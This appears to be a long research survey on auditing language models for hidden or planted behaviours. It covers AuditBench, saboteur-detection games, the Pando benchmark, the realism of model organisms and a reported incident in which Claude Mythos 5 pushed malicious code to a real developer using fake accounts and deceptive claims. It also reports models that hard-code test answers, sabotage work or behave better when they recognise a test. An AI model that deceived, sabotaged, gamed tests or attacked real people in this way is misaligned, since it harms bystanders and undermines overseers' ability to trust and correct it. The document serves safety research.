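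Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was the investigator. In each attempt, it questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens of its own, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of the ten matched the planted one. This is easier than judging whether an answer is "harmful", because the judge can compare the guesses with a written description. The researchers ran 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, or 896 per configuration.

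Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because an agent that put flattery on every list would be right about all four flattering models without any evidence. Running the same agent on an untrained Llama, as a null model, would show how many matches come from such habitual guesses.

### Which tools helped?

Every configuration included plain chat, and twelve added a tool. Three of the black-box tools change how the target model produces text. Prefilling forces the first words of its reply. User sampling makes it write the next user message instead of an answer, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation. Each also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent receives all the outputs. The last black-box tool supplied reports from Petri, an automated auditor that had already held many conversations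 with the target.

The white-box tools included SAE features and the logit lens, which translates activations at an intermediate layer directly into likely next words. Another tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two more tools used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model answers. One direction was meant to increase honesty, and the other imitated the effect of prefilled text that draws out confessions.

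| Tool added to plain chat | Access | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri reports | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

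The 58.0% figure averages two very different results. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. Since all the groups are the same size, its average on models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%. The gap probably arises because document-trained models learned their behaviour from running text, so asking them to continue raw text can bring some of that text back.

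Scaffolded tools also let an agent collect more samples from the target, because the limit of 25,000 tokens did not count what the tools returned. An agent could get 100 answers with one short request. The comparison therefore shows that these tools help an agent with a fixed amount of writing to do, but not that they would perform best if every agent could take the same number of samples from the target.

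White-box tools helped on only one of the four groups of models. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching transcript-trained models, success stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training against confession, white-box tools averaged 3.5 points below plain chat on document-trained models and 3.8 points below it on transcript-trained ones. Transcript-trained models with the stronger training were the hardest group, with an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool of any kind beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 points.

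Some tools did much better on individual models than on average. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the document-trained version, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat, 8 with SAE features (several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government), 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. However, this model was one of 12 on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees.

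No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When scaffolded user sampling made the model write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

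A tool can reveal good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by scoring the tools' outputs separately from the agent's conclusions, with a classifier that was given the right answer and checked whether each output pointed towards it.

Agents often made poor use of their tools. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion without scaffolding, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the target's response often started it with words the target would probably have chosen anyway.

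Some tools distracted the agent from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They identified the planted deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents with plain chat, but they identified the strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty hurt performance more, because steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not been trained for, and the agent followed these false leads.

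The agent did not always form the right hypothesis, even when it had relevant evidence. One model, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only returns the expected test answers and presents it as a full solution. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of programming contests, which is close to the behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that evidence fits a known answer is much easier than thinking of the answer. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might therefore get more from the same tools, so some of the low scores may reflect the investigator more than the tools.

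### A game with innocent models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two benign models, an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a variant of it trained on documents about the principles Claude should follow. They also trained three variants of the internal version to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it.

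An automated auditor based on Petri held about 2,100 conversations with the five models, starting from roughly 700 different instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the reports. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and coin flips would have a 1 in 32 chance of labelling all five models correctly.

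Working alone, the automated auditor singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had collected clear examples of sabotage by the other two and had usually described them correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall summary omitted them and they barely affected the average scores. If, hypothetically, sabotage raised the scores of 10 conversations out of 2,100 by 9 points each, the average would rise by only 0.04. The researcher found the examples by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

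The benign models made the task harder because they behaved worse than the public version of Sonnet 4.5. One of them gave a plainly false report when acting as a monitor. Treutlein and colleagues say that average scores alone would have revealed every saboteur if the comparison had been with the public version. An audit's success can therefore depend on which benign models it uses for comparison.

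### Is the answer key right?

Researchers who train a model to behave in a certain way still have to check that it does. Sheshadri and colleagues put each of their 56 models through 50 conversations designed to bring out its planted behaviour. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than Llama without this training did.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter standard to smaller versions of the same models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built on Qwen 3 14B. They screened 13 of these and found that only 7 clearly showed the documented behaviour. A score that counts every miss against the auditor is unfair when the model doesn't show its planted behaviour. The main AuditBench results come from the larger Llama models, so this finding does not directly affect them.

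Training can also plant behaviours that nobody intended. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models for unplanned behaviours, they found that many models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger training against confession. A bug had caused it by putting a user's message where the assistant's should have been in about 11% of the training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. On a test of the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

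An auditor who had reported the invented replies would have been right about the model but wrong according to the answer key. Researchers who plant a behaviour know that the model has it, but they don't necessarily know what else is wrong with the model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also find problems that Llama had before the researchers trained it.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that researchers check other things besides the planted behaviour, such as whether the model keeps its general abilities. For their game, Marks and colleagues reported only how often the target behaviour appeared, according to the paper's table of earlier work.

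Kane and colleagues also tested a way of auditing that takes advantage of training itself. They suspected that a model which already has a behaviour in some hidden context would learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model without it. The auditor trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but updates only a random fraction p of the adjustable parameters. The score is

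R = (strength of the behaviour after training the fraction p) / (strength after training all of them).

A high score after training only a small fraction of the parameters suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The test used five models trained to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers, each paired with a well-behaved control. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them in all five pairs. The method also separated the seven AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen, even though its training examples only resembled the planted behaviours.

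The auditor has to suspect the right kind of behaviour in advance, whereas the AuditBench agent starts with no hint. The method does not reveal the context in which the behaviour appears, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

### What if the model will explain itself?

A white-box tool may appear to help when the auditor could have got the same information by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. With the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, for example, SAE features led the agent to ask about regulation, but well-chosen prompts exposed the same behaviour more often. The success with SAE features therefore does not show that the auditor needed to look inside the model.

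To separate the two sources of information, Zhong and colleagues controlled what a model reveals about itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer yes-or-no questions by following hidden decision trees. Each question describes a case with ten named fields, such as the price and colour of a car, and the tree uses one to four of them. They trained a third of the models to explain their answers correctly, gave a third no training in explanation, and trained a third to give confident explanations based on fields that the tree does not use.

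One of the paper's examples concerns an AI system that decides whether to violate a policy. The tree uses three fields. On an input with low oversight, logging switched off and an estimated risk of 90 out of 100, it works as follows:

1. Oversight is low, so the tree goes on to check logging.
2. Logging is off, so it goes on to check the risk.
3. The risk is above 70, so the answer is yes.

A faithful explanation names these three conditions. The misleading explanation attributes the model's "yes" to the user being unauthorised, the request being complex and the user's trust score being low. These details are all true of this input, so the explanation sounds reasonable. But the model would still answer yes if a trusted, authorised user made a simple request.

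The auditing agents in *Pando* could not choose such a test. Each received the model's answers to ten random inputs, and most also received the output of one tool on those inputs. GPT-5.1 then wrote a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers to these new inputs that the rule predicts. Ten inputs are few for the deeper trees. A tree with three fields has eight paths, and if all are equally likely, ten random inputs miss about two of them on average. With four fields and sixteen paths, they miss about eight.

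### How much can a tool add?

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a white-box tool can contribute. Let D be the examples, V the model's explanation, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(…) is the information about the answer that the tool's output adds for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the output adds none, the tool cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. If it adds 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information in a coin flip, the tool can raise this accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

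The table gives the percentage of answers that each agent predicted correctly. The averages have margins of about two points either way.

| Information in addition to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
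| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation was faithful, reading it worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or misleading, gradient-based tools added roughly 3 to 5 points. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is to each input word, and relevance patching computes a similar score with modified rules. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not reliably help.

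GPT-5.1 fell short of the ideal predictor that the bound describes. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that generated random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. Without using tool outputs or explanations, it scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on those with misleading ones, where relevance patching scored only slightly higher. The program's design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a decision tree, which gave it an advantage. Even so, its scores show that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the examples, so part of the gain from gradients may have come from helping GPT-5.1 use the examples better.

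Gradients have a clearer advantage in identifying which fields matter. On models without explanations, GPT-5.1 identified the fields with an average F1 of 78.4% using relevance patching and 61.6% using examples alone, while the voting program scored 68.0%. This lead only partly carried over to accuracy because the agent also had to find the right cut-offs, such as a risk above 70. With four-field trees, all the language-model agents predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly.

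### Why gradients did better than SAE features

One of the models answers yes if a car is used and no if it is new. For a used BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, followed by its price at 6.82 and its year at 4.80. Colour had the lowest, 0.91. In the last layer, the SAE feature with the largest effect was labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". Other ways of selecting SAE features gave more relevant labels. Some of these were about the condition of cars, but many others were about car brands, models and safety.

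Zhong and colleagues measured this difference on 80 models that judge cars. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depends on which field is being scored, and how much more depends on whether the tree uses that field. The shares were 3% and 56% for relevance patching, 47% and 2% for the logit lens, and 33% and 0.2% for one method of selecting SAE features. The last two tools mostly detected that the input mentioned a price or a brand, information the agent already had.

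Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent spend 25.5 hours trying to improve the auditor, at a cost of about $600. The agent tried 78 variants, including many that used SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals. The best variant combined existing gradient methods with clearer instructions, and raised accuracy on the car models only from 80.7% to 82.7%.

### Do the rankings conflict?

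The two benchmarks produced similar results for similar tools. In both, SAE features and the logit lens improved the average result only slightly, and information obtained through prompting was at least as useful as any white-box tool when prompting could get the model to reveal its planted behaviour. Both also show that a tool's usefulness depends on how the researchers trained the target model.

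AuditBench and *Pando* favour different white-box tools mainly because they tested different ones. In AuditBench, the strongest were activation oracles and steering derived from prefilled text, each of which beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. *Pando* tested neither, and AuditBench did not test gradients. The results for prefilling conflict more directly. Without scaffolding, it did not improve the average in AuditBench, but in *Pando* it added almost 9 points if the model had learned to explain itself honestly and subtracted about 2 if it had learned to mislead. Prefilling had less to reveal in AuditBench because most of the models there rarely confess, and the agents also had to think of good opening words themselves.

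The tasks differ too. An AuditBench agent is not told what sort of behaviour to look for, and a single good clue may be enough to identify it. In *Pando*, the agent has all ten fields and must predict individual answers, which suits a tool that ranks parts of the input. Gradients are less obviously useful to an agent that has not yet found a question that makes the model respond strangely.

Zhong and colleagues object that AuditBench doesn't control what models reveal about themselves or limit the number of prompts, so it cannot isolate the contribution of white-box tools. This is a fair criticism of conclusions about the tools. It matters less to a company that wants to find problems before releasing a model, because the company can use as many prompts as it likes and finding a behaviour is useful even if it only took asking the model.

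The case for white-box access is strongest where prompting fails. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. But white-box tools did not help substantially on the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit either, and in *Pando* the best white-box tool added less than 5 points on models that did not explain their behaviour. Both benchmarks used planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to detect than behaviours that arise in ordinary training.

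## Do results on built models hold for naturally trained ones?

Researchers build compiled transformers and plant behaviours in language models to test a method on cases where they know the answer. The results apply to ordinary models only if the two kinds of model are alike in the ways that affect the method, and nobody has established that they are. Two models can show the same planted behaviour equally often, yet one can be several times easier to audit because of its training.

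Sleeper agents, which Barez and colleagues discuss, are models that researchers trained to hide deceptive behaviour from standard tests. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behaviour from the models' activations. The same detector might work on a model that became deceptive in ordinary training, or it might respond to something that only deliberate training produces. To find out, researchers would need a naturally deceptive model, but they would already have to know it was deceptive, which is what the detector was meant to establish.

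The experimenter's regress therefore applies to built models too. They let researchers judge a method without relying on its own results, but researchers then have to judge whether a built model is a good substitute for a naturally trained one, and any measure of resemblance is another proxy. Physicists had to make the same kind of judgment about the artificial pulses in their gravitational-wave detectors.

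Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with SAEs and other networks trained to stand in for part of a model. A mechanism missing from the stand-in may still be present in the original. Researchers can at least run interchange tests on both networks and compare the results. But a model with a planted behaviour has no particular original to compare it with, because it represents models that may not exist yet.

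### How realistic are the InterpBench networks?

Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the InterpBench tasks, using only examples of inputs and correct outputs, and compared them with three kinds of built network of the same size. One kind came straight from the Tracr compiler. The other two were semi-synthetic, one trained with interchange intervention training (IIT) and the other with its strict version (SIIT).

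The first comparison was between histograms of the weights in one matrix, for the program that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x". The distance between two histograms is their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of weights that fall in the i-th bar of each. It is zero if the histograms are identical.

In the second comparison, they ran the circuit-finding program ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds. They replaced every component that ACDC rejected with its average activation, then measured the network's accuracy. If a built network resembles an ordinary one, its accuracy should rise and fall at the same thresholds as the ordinary network's.

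| Built network | Distance from the ordinary network's weights, one task | Correlation with the ordinary network's accuracy, average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled with Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The semi-synthetic (SIIT) networks are clearly closer to ordinary networks than the compiled ones are. ACDC tended to recover the known circuit more accurately in compiled networks than in SIIT ones, so a test on compiled networks alone would probably have overstated how well ACDC works.

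Neither measure comes close to proving that the networks compute in similar ways. Shuffling the weights within a matrix would ruin a network without changing its weight histogram. The second measure depends on ACDC, one of the methods the benchmark was built to test. A high correlation means that ACDC's choices affect both networks similarly, which could happen even if ACDC made the same mistakes on both. Nobody can rule this out, because the ordinary network's circuit is unknown.

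The IIT networks look the most natural on both measures, although they don't reliably contain the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the difference from SIIT too small to support strong claims. They suggest that IIT networks may behave more naturally because their training leaves some components unrestricted. If so, the restrictions that make researchers more certain of the circuit also make the network less natural. Each of these networks, including the naturally trained ones, is also tiny and performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

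### Narrow training leaves traces

Models with planted behaviours are built from real language models, so their size and most of their abilities are realistic. The training that plants the behaviour may not be. It is usually narrow fine-tuning, or further training on data about a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text.

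The study covered 33 models, fine-tuned from seven language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or sports, and six to keep a word secret in a guessing game. The last had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

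For each model, the researchers took the beginnings of 10,000 ordinary web texts and ran them through both the fine-tuned model and the original. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer's activations,

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

They then translated δ into words with the Patchscope tool. At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the subject of the fine-tuning, depending on the model. They also added δ to the activations while the model wrote. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a "cozy cat coffee".

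An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models. Another language model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had roughly identified the purpose of the training. The agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the models and at least 4 on 30%. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not receive the activation results scored at least 2 on 39% and at least 4 on 1%. An agent that received the results but sent no prompts scored at least 2 on 82%.

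Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time, whatever the input. To test this idea, they restored the original model's activations along δ and left everything else unchanged:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that points along δ. Replacing this part made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third was unclear because almost any such replacement disrupted it.

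Broader training did not leave such clear traces. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base models and found no clear trace of the chat training. Three models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images had only faint traces. The comparison between narrow training and chat training is imperfect, because the researchers did not have the developers' training data and because few words are distinctive of a broad purpose such as "being a helpful assistant". But narrow training stood out even when it was combined with chat training. The agent did about as well when it compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model, although the difference between them also included all of the chat training.

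Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data to weaken the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade was above 2. However, the models also believed the false facts less firmly, especially one small Llama model. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback. They recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

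### Attempts to build more realistic models

A weaker belief could leave a fainter trace, so it is useful to compare training methods on models that show the behaviour equally strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points. AuditBench had also found large differences between training methods, but without this control.

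Under these conditions, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the habit. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The control for strength may partly explain the disagreement with Minder and colleagues, although the two studies also used different tools and models.

Two other changes had larger effects. The first was to imitate how a habit might arise during a developer's own training. OLMo 2 is an open model whose public training data includes pairs of answers, used in direct preference optimisation (DPO) to teach it which answer to prefer. Szablewski and colleagues repeated OLMo's DPO stage after altering some of the data to fit the habit. On average, activation oracles identified the habit in models trained this way only 10.8% of the time.

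The second was distillation, in which a fresh model learns from the answers of a model that already has the habit. The oracles were right 16.3% of the time on these student models, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. The students were trained on their teachers' ordinary-looking answers, which may be why there was less to detect.

If these models are more realistic, then earlier benchmarks made white-box tools look better than they are. But their realism is an assumption based on how researchers made them, because nobody has a model that developed a preference for Italian food by accident to compare them with. The tools also generally needed the original model for comparison, and an auditor of a frontier model may have no suitable version without the behaviour.

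*How to train your model organism* proposes measuring realism directly. Its criteria include general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, and whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the original model's. Mixing chat data into the training can make a model less realistic by these criteria. When the researchers planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in Llama 3.1 8B, adding chat data made the reasoning easier to tell from the original's in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the added data, such as its bullet points. Even before mixing, their activations had shown almost no trace of the planting that it could remove.

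The researchers instead recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights partway back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_planted.

With q at 0.8, a model biased by patients' age showed the bias as often as before, while its medical accuracy and reasoning style moved closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak for the researchers' purposes. The researchers acknowledge that their criteria are only proxies for realism, and that a model could be made to score well on them without being more realistic. The same regress therefore arises in choosing what "realistic" means.

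### Does failure count for more than success?

Many researchers accept that a method's success on a built model proves little but think that its failure is informative. Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench this way, arguing that a method that cannot find the right circuits in their small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models.

The argument is valid if built models are easier than ordinary ones in every respect that matters to the method. A method that fails on built models would then also fail on ordinary ones, but success on built models would not show that it works on ordinary ones.

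To illustrate the size of this asymmetry with invented numbers, suppose that half of all proposed methods work on ordinary models, and that all of these also work on built models. Suppose also that 80% of the methods that fail on ordinary models work on built ones. Success on a built model then raises the probability that a method works on ordinary models from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%, while failure lowers it to zero.

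Now suppose that 10% of the good methods fail on built models because of some peculiarity in how researchers made the models. After a failure, the probability that the method is good is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. The failure is still evidence against the method but no longer refutes it.

Some built test cases have peculiarities, such as the small gradients of the InterpBench networks and the heavy overlap between features in some of the artificial activations used to test SAEs.

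Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* examines 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed more about the planted habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Both models in one pair showed the false beliefs about cakes roughly 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens produced relevant words less often for that model than for the healthy one.

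The same researchers used DPO to retrain 80 of the *Pando* models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. It may therefore have performed poorly in *Pando* partly because the models were damaged, although this evidence is a correlation and concerns only one of the nine tools they tried.

However, damage does not always hide a behaviour. Among the medical models with a racial bias, the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, revealed more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Among the models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation (correlation −0.40). So no general correction could convert scores on damaged models into scores on healthy ones.

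How much a failure counts against a method depends on the cause. A method that fails because a built model has tiny gradients may do well on models with normal gradients. If it fails on models built in several unrelated ways, the failure is less likely to come from a peculiarity the models share. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made by many different procedures, which would make both failures and successes more informative.

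### Methods tried on released models

Better evidence would come from applying methods that worked on built models to a model that nobody made for testing, and confirming the results independently. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, came close to this with open models from Chinese companies. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them. But they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge and that training suppresses it.

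The researchers chose 90 questions on 12 subjects and put them to two Qwen3 models. To establish the facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, answer each question 20 times. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that appeared in at least three answers and that a different model had verified. They could then score an answer by how many of these facts it mentioned or contradicted.

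Many of the methods had previously been tested on models trained to lie or keep secrets. Three increased truthful answers most reliably: having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it to be honest about unrelated matters. The first resembles the text-completion tool that did best in AuditBench. Steering activations towards honesty was less reliable than these three, and in AuditBench it had made the auditor less successful. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but none eliminated false answers.

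Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect the false answers. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes were about as accurate and took less compute to run, even though the researchers had trained them on unrelated data.

These results are encouraging evidence that methods tested on built models transfer to other models, especially methods that need only prompts. But the developers trained the censorship in deliberately, so it may resemble a planted behaviour more than a tendency that arises by accident. The confirmation also covers only what the models said. People can check both the models' statements about Tiananmen Square and the reference answers against historical records, but these records do not show which internal mechanism produced a false statement. There is also no comparable record of a model's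 goals for checking a method that reports a hidden objective.

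## What can be checked in a claim that a model is aligned?

A claim that a model is aligned covers how the model behaves in tested situations, how it would behave in untested ones, and why it behaves as it does. Nobody has a record of the model's goals, but researchers can count how often it behaves well in tests. Good test results are evidence about how it would behave in untested situations and why, but someone has to judge how strong that evidence is.

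The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has counted how often models continue sabotage that is already under way when a test begins. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never.

A finding that a model "never" misbehaved is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent tests, the chance of seeing no misconduct is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is above roughly 3/n, so 300 tests without misconduct make a rate above 1% unlikely. The calculation assumes that later situations resemble the tests. AISI warns that its tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. In an account of earlier tests, AISI calls finding out whether a model will misbehave "a significantly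 harder scientific problem" than measuring what it can do.

### A test that reached real people

The direct test of alignment gives a model a real chance to do harm, and in July 2026 AISI came close to running that test by accident. It was testing seven models on hacking exercises that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs.

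*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article on the technology news site XenoSpectrum, describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there without properly checking that it was connected to the target. The project belonged to a developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 created an account, submitted malicious code to the project and emailed the developer to urge approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 used a fake account to vouch for it. The project's developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

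Investigators can use the logs to answer most questions about what the model did, and can search them on a large scale. AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar conduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why did Mythos 5 attack?

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5's alignment on 23 October. Anthropic studied the transcript of the worst run in detail and reviewed the other eight. The transcripts show how the model behaved with real people and what it was immediately trying to do. When a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, the model called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them and then tried to add the malicious code again, which it would not have done if the mistake had been honest. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

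It is harder to say why the model was willing to attack a stranger. It may have thought the stranger was simulated. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, did not establish when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the model called GitHub "genuinely real", although it still treated the developers as part of the test.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) tested the explanation that the model attacked because it thought its target was simulated, by rebuilding the situation and changing it. If the explanation were right, the model should have attacked less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test, but it did not. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often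 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though Mythos 5 stood out.

These experiments are good evidence that the simulation argument does not fully explain the attacks, but they leave at least two other explanations. Mythos 5 may have given finishing the task more weight than the harm, and produced the simulation argument because it allowed the attack to continue. Or it may not have believed the statement that its target was real, which was false in AISI's replays, where the targets were simulated. Both explanations predict the same attacks and similar written reasoning. The model's answers to direct questions do not show which is correct either, because a model may reason differently when questioned than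 when working on a task.

Recognising harm seems to make some difference. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun.

Anthropic can also look for a cause in the model's training, which outsiders cannot do. But Anthropic found no single root cause in training when it investigated a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

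Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This lets evaluators act without determining the model's motive. The rule is sensible for safety, because a model that attacks people whenever it thinks they are simulated is dangerous if it can mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July.

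### Are newer models better behaved?

Both investigations found that newer models did much less of this. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. AISI found that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested.

A simple formula shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test. The measured rate of misconduct is

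a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the test runs it recognises as tests and in 40% of the others. If it recognises 20% of the runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 33%. If a newer model has the same two rates but recognises 80% of the runs, the measured rate falls to 12%, although the newer model is just as dangerous when it doesn't recognise a test.

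Researchers can compare a model's behaviour in runs where it writes that it may be in a test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. This helps only if models that detect signs of a test usually write that down. The two kinds of run may also differ in other ways, since an artificial-looking situation could be both easier to recognise as a test and less likely to prompt misbehaviour.

### How sound papers could support a false assessment

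Deciding what such results mean for a model's alignment is a hard-to-supervise task, the kind on which Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement errs systematically. They are concerned about a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Agent N and human researchers study the next model, Agent N+1, and produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

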